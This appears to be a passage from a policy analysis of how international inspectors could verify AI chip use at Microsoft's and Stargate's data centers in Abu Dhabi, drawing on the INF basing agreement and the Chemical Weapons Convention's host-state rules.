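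### Soviet inspectors at American missile bases

In 1987 the United States had to arrange for the Soviet Union, its main rival, to inspect American sites in other countries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December, required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many of the American missiles were in western Europe. Article XI gave each side the right to inspect the other's territory and "the territories of basing countries", but those countries were not parties to the treaty.

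Washington therefore needed their consent. Three days later it signed a separate agreement in Brussels with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (U.S. Department of Defense, *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*). The five hosts agreed to allow Soviet inspections on their territory and promised to help the United States carry them out. They kept the right to enforce their own laws except where they had agreed otherwise.

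The United States chose the officials who escorted the inspectors, and the host country could nominate one or more of these escorts. The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for meeting its treaty obligations at these bases. If Belgian police had stopped a Soviet team at the airport, Moscow could have held Washington responsible, even though Washington had no authority over the police.

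The agreement left the hosts little room for delay. Each host had 15 days to object to anyone on the Soviet list of inspectors, and could do so only if that person had committed a crime or been expelled. The host then had to issue visas valid for at least two years. Once the Americans told a host that the Soviet aircraft had filed a flight plan, the host had 90 minutes to approve the flight. The inspectors had to reach the base within nine hours of naming it.

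The hosts did get some protection. Together with the Americans, they could examine the inspectors' equipment and impound anything the inspection did not require. They could also ask the Americans for a briefing afterwards. Washington needed the hosts' consent before agreeing with Moscow to any change in the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts' rights, interests or obligations.

A similar agreement could work for Abu Dhabi. The UAE would consent in advance and issue the visas, American officials would lead the escort with Emiratis alongside, and the United States would answer to the other parties. But while an American commander could order soldiers to open a missile base, the US government would need a statute, license condition or contract to make Microsoft open a data center. The guards at a Khazna building also work for an Emirati company.

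The UAE would also have more to lose from inspections than Belgium did. Soviet inspectors went to Belgium to see American missiles, but inspectors in Abu Dhabi might see records of an Emirati ministry's work. The ministry would probably demand limits on which logs they could read. If those limits covered logs from a large share of the chips, the inspectors could not rule out a hidden training run on those chips.

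### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a multilateral treaty that took effect in 1997, has rules for foreign sites. In its verification annex, the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a "Host State" is a state with another party's facilities on its territory. The table compares the rules for such facilities with those in the missile agreement.

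| | Missile bases, 1987 | Chemical weapons, foreign facilities |
|---|---|---|
| How the host consents | By a separate agreement with the United States | By joining the convention |
| Who escorts | Officials the United States chooses, including any the host nominates | Officials the inspected state chooses, and the host's if it wishes |
| Who may reject inspectors | The host, for past crimes or expulsion | The inspected state and the host, without giving a reason |
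| Who answers for a breach | The United States | The inspected state for the facility, and the host for its duty to help |

The chemical weapons rules are better for an inspection agency in one respect, because a host that has joined owes the agency a direct duty to help. But the host and the inspected state can each reject inspectors within 30 days of acknowledging the list of names. Either can also object later, but once it has been notified of an inspection, it cannot object to members of that inspection's team. If the same rule applied to AI, Washington could keep every Chinese national off the teams that visited American facilities in Abu Dhabi, even if the UAE had accepted them.

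The convention also covers facilities in countries that have not joined. If the United States had joined an AI agreement with similar rules and the UAE had not, Washington would have to take "all necessary measures" to arrange access, including getting the UAE to accept the inspectors. If it failed, it could still meet its obligations by showing that it had taken those measures, even if no inspector ever entered the data center.

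If the UAE had joined but the United States had not, the UAE would have to take all necessary measures to get inspectors into a place under American jurisdiction or control. It could let them into Microsoft's site, but it might be unable to get the usage logs. It would again have to show what it had tried.

The host-state rules apply to facilities "of another State", which would include an American military base in the UAE but probably not an American company's commercial building, such as Microsoft's site. Under the convention, the state where a private chemical factory is located is normally responsible for declaring it and admitting inspectors. If negotiators copied these rules into an AI agreement, the UAE would probably become the inspected state for Microsoft's site. To give the United States that role, they would have to specify that a company's data centers abroad count as facilities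 of its home state.

### How AI proposals assign a site

Proposals for international AI agreements often don't specify who could let inspectors into a foreign-run data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would require states to move all clusters of AI chips above a small size into monitored facilities. Its notes describe international checks that all parties have centralized "their chips" and, for smaller data centers, oversight of "domestic" efforts. Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi could count as American under "their chips", since an American company owns them, but "domestic" suggests that the UAE would be responsible.

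*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organization certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. States could then refuse to export AI chips to a jurisdiction without a certificate. The UAE would have good reason to cooperate, because its chip supply would depend on its certificate. But the inspectors would need to decide how far they could blame Emirati regulators for records that Microsoft kept in the United States.

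Richardson and colleagues consider a different approach, in which governments use data center operators as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. This would place Microsoft's site under American authority, whoever owned the building, but it would not get inspectors inside. It would also let governments act on chips already abroad, which export controls do less well.

Older arms treaties are worded more precisely. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by Croatia's official gazette, Narodne novine, requires each state to destroy weapons that it "owns or possesses" and those in any place under its "jurisdiction or control". The table applies these terms, and the operator's nationality, to two kinds of site in Abu Dhabi.

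| If the agreement assigns sites by | Microsoft in a Khazna building | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | UAE | UAE |
| Jurisdiction | Both states | Both states |
| The state's control over the place | UAE | UAE |
| The operator's control over the computers | United States | United States |
| Ownership by the state itself | Neither, as far as is known | Possibly the UAE, depending on G42's shareholders |
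| Ownership by a state's companies | United States | Probably the UAE |
| The operator's nationality | United States | United States |

"Control" is the most ambiguous term. In arms treaties it usually refers to a state's power over a place, such as a military base or occupied territory. In that sense, the UAE controls the site. But AI negotiators might mean control over the computers, which would suggest that the United States has control. They could avoid the ambiguity by defining the term separately for buildings, chips and software.

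The wording would matter even more if an agreement limited each country's total computing power. If the agreement assigned sites by territory, Stargate UAE's chips would count toward the Emirati limit, and American companies could avoid the US limit by building in the UAE. If it assigned them by the operator's nationality, the UAE could host a very large cluster without using any of its own limit. If it assigned them by ownership, companies could move chips from one country's total to another's by selling them.

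Assigning a site to both states would close some of these gaps. Both would have to declare the site, so inspectors could compare the declarations, but the chips should count toward only one state's limit. If inspectors couldn't get access, however, each state could blame the other. To prevent this, the agreement could make the UAE responsible for entry and the United States responsible for the operator's records, so inspectors would know which government had broken its promise.

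### What inspectors would get

The table is for a team that wants to visit Microsoft's site in a Khazna building. "Consent" means a government permits the inspection and uses its legal power to make companies cooperate.

| Who consents | Entry | Chip counts | Usage logs | Staff interviews | Software access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | Yes, with escorts | Full, with random checks | Yes, with limits to protect customers | Yes, on agreed subjects | Supervised tests |
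| Only Washington | No | Microsoft's records, with no check on site | Copies Microsoft can obtain from abroad | Staff in the United States | Demonstrations from the United States |
| Only Abu Dhabi | Yes | Racks and labels, with no reliable inventory | Power and visitor records; Core42's logs for services it runs | Khazna's staff, and perhaps Microsoft's local staff | Little or none |
| Neither | No | Estimates from satellite images and public records | No | Perhaps former employees | No |

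With both governments' consent, the inspectors could compare different kinds of evidence. If Microsoft's logs showed idle chips while Khazna's meters showed heavy power use, they could ask an engineer to explain. But the Stored Communications Act might still stop Microsoft from showing them customers' files, and an Emirati ministry would probably object to sharing its files with anyone. The inspectors might have to settle for logs of how many chips each customer used and for how long.

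If Washington consented but the UAE did not, the inspectors could still learn a great deal. They could visit Microsoft's offices near Seattle, interview the engineers who run Azure and watch the company query the machines in Abu Dhabi. American authorities could also demand the logs under US law. But the inspectors could not check Microsoft's list against what is in the building, and anyone who filmed the racks for them would risk prosecution in the UAE.

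If only Abu Dhabi consented, inspectors could see the building but not the computing work inside it. Khazna could show them power records, delivery logs and camera footage. Emirati officials could order Microsoft's local staff to answer questions, but those employees might not know what customers were doing. Microsoft could also stop the machines remotely before the visit, so the inspectors would see only idle chips.

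Washington would have trouble finding a legal reason to forbid a simple count of the racks. If the count reveals no controlled technology, the deemed-reexport rules do not apply. The president could try to use emergency sanctions powers to stop Americans from helping the agency, and BIS could threaten future chip shipments, but neither would prevent Khazna from letting inspectors in.

Abu Dhabi could offer inspectors more by itself at Stargate UAE. If G42 owns the chips, it should have purchase records and serial numbers that inspectors could check against the chips in the racks. OpenAI and Oracle would still have most of the information about how customers used the cluster.

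Without either government's consent, inspectors would depend on what they could see from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that large data centers will be fairly easy to verify, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from the cooling equipment and power lines visible in satellite images, but the images can't show who is using the chips. The Emirati plan to disperse the rest of the campus and put some buildings underground would make those estimates harder.

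### What would make each promise credible

The UAE already admits inspectors to its nuclear sites. Its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States required it to bring an Additional Protocol into force before Washington would license nuclear exports to it. The protocol gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency broader access, sometimes at short notice. The UAE complied in December 2010, and later built four reactors under the agency's safeguards.

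The nuclear case is a good model for AI chips because Washington obtained the promise of inspections before it delivered the goods. Its position on chips is weaker because the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register freed approved entities from the licence requirement without obliging anyone to admit inspectors. If G42's approval ends in April 2027, BIS could make new licences conditional on access to the site. That condition would bind G42, but the Emirati government would have to make its own promise about visas, immunity and the penal code.

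A binding treaty or a separate agreement like the 1987 one would be the clearest way for the UAE to admit inspectors. It could name the sites, set deadlines for visas and give inspectors immunity. It should also authorize employees to provide information, so that nobody at Khazna or Microsoft could be prosecuted under Article 178 for helping. A data embassy agreement could include similar terms.

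Washington would need to show that it could make operators cooperate. Congress could pass a law requiring American companies to give the agency specified records from their data centers abroad, with penalties for refusing. BIS could create a licence exception for AI inspectors, as it did for chemical weapons inspectors. If both were in place before the first visit, a later administration would have to change the law or the regulations openly to stop cooperating.

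Other countries might still doubt an American promise. A 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection of a US facility if the inspection might threaten national security. If Congress added the same exception to an AI law, a president could use it to block access to the clusters that worried China most. The United States also left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it.

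Contracts could cover details that governments tend to overlook. Microsoft's lease could require Khazna to admit an authorized team within a fixed number of hours. Microsoft could also state in its cloud contracts that inspectors may see how many chips customers use, which would weaken later objections. Microsoft and G42 could extend the IGAA's arbitration to blocked visits, though a government ban on the inspection would probably excuse the company that obeyed it.

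Frequent visits would test these promises better than a single visit in a crisis. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, a 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, according to the notes to the 2025 draft AI treaty. Repeated visits to Abu Dhabi would show whether visas arrived on time and whether Microsoft's inventory matched what was in the racks.

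The inspectors would know immediately if the UAE broke its promise by refusing them visas or entry to the site, but they might not learn for months if Washington broke its own by letting Microsoft leave a secret project out of its logs. The agency should therefore ask to install its own power meters at the site and compare their readings with Microsoft's logs. It would need Emirati permission to install the meters and American cooperation to interpret the readings.
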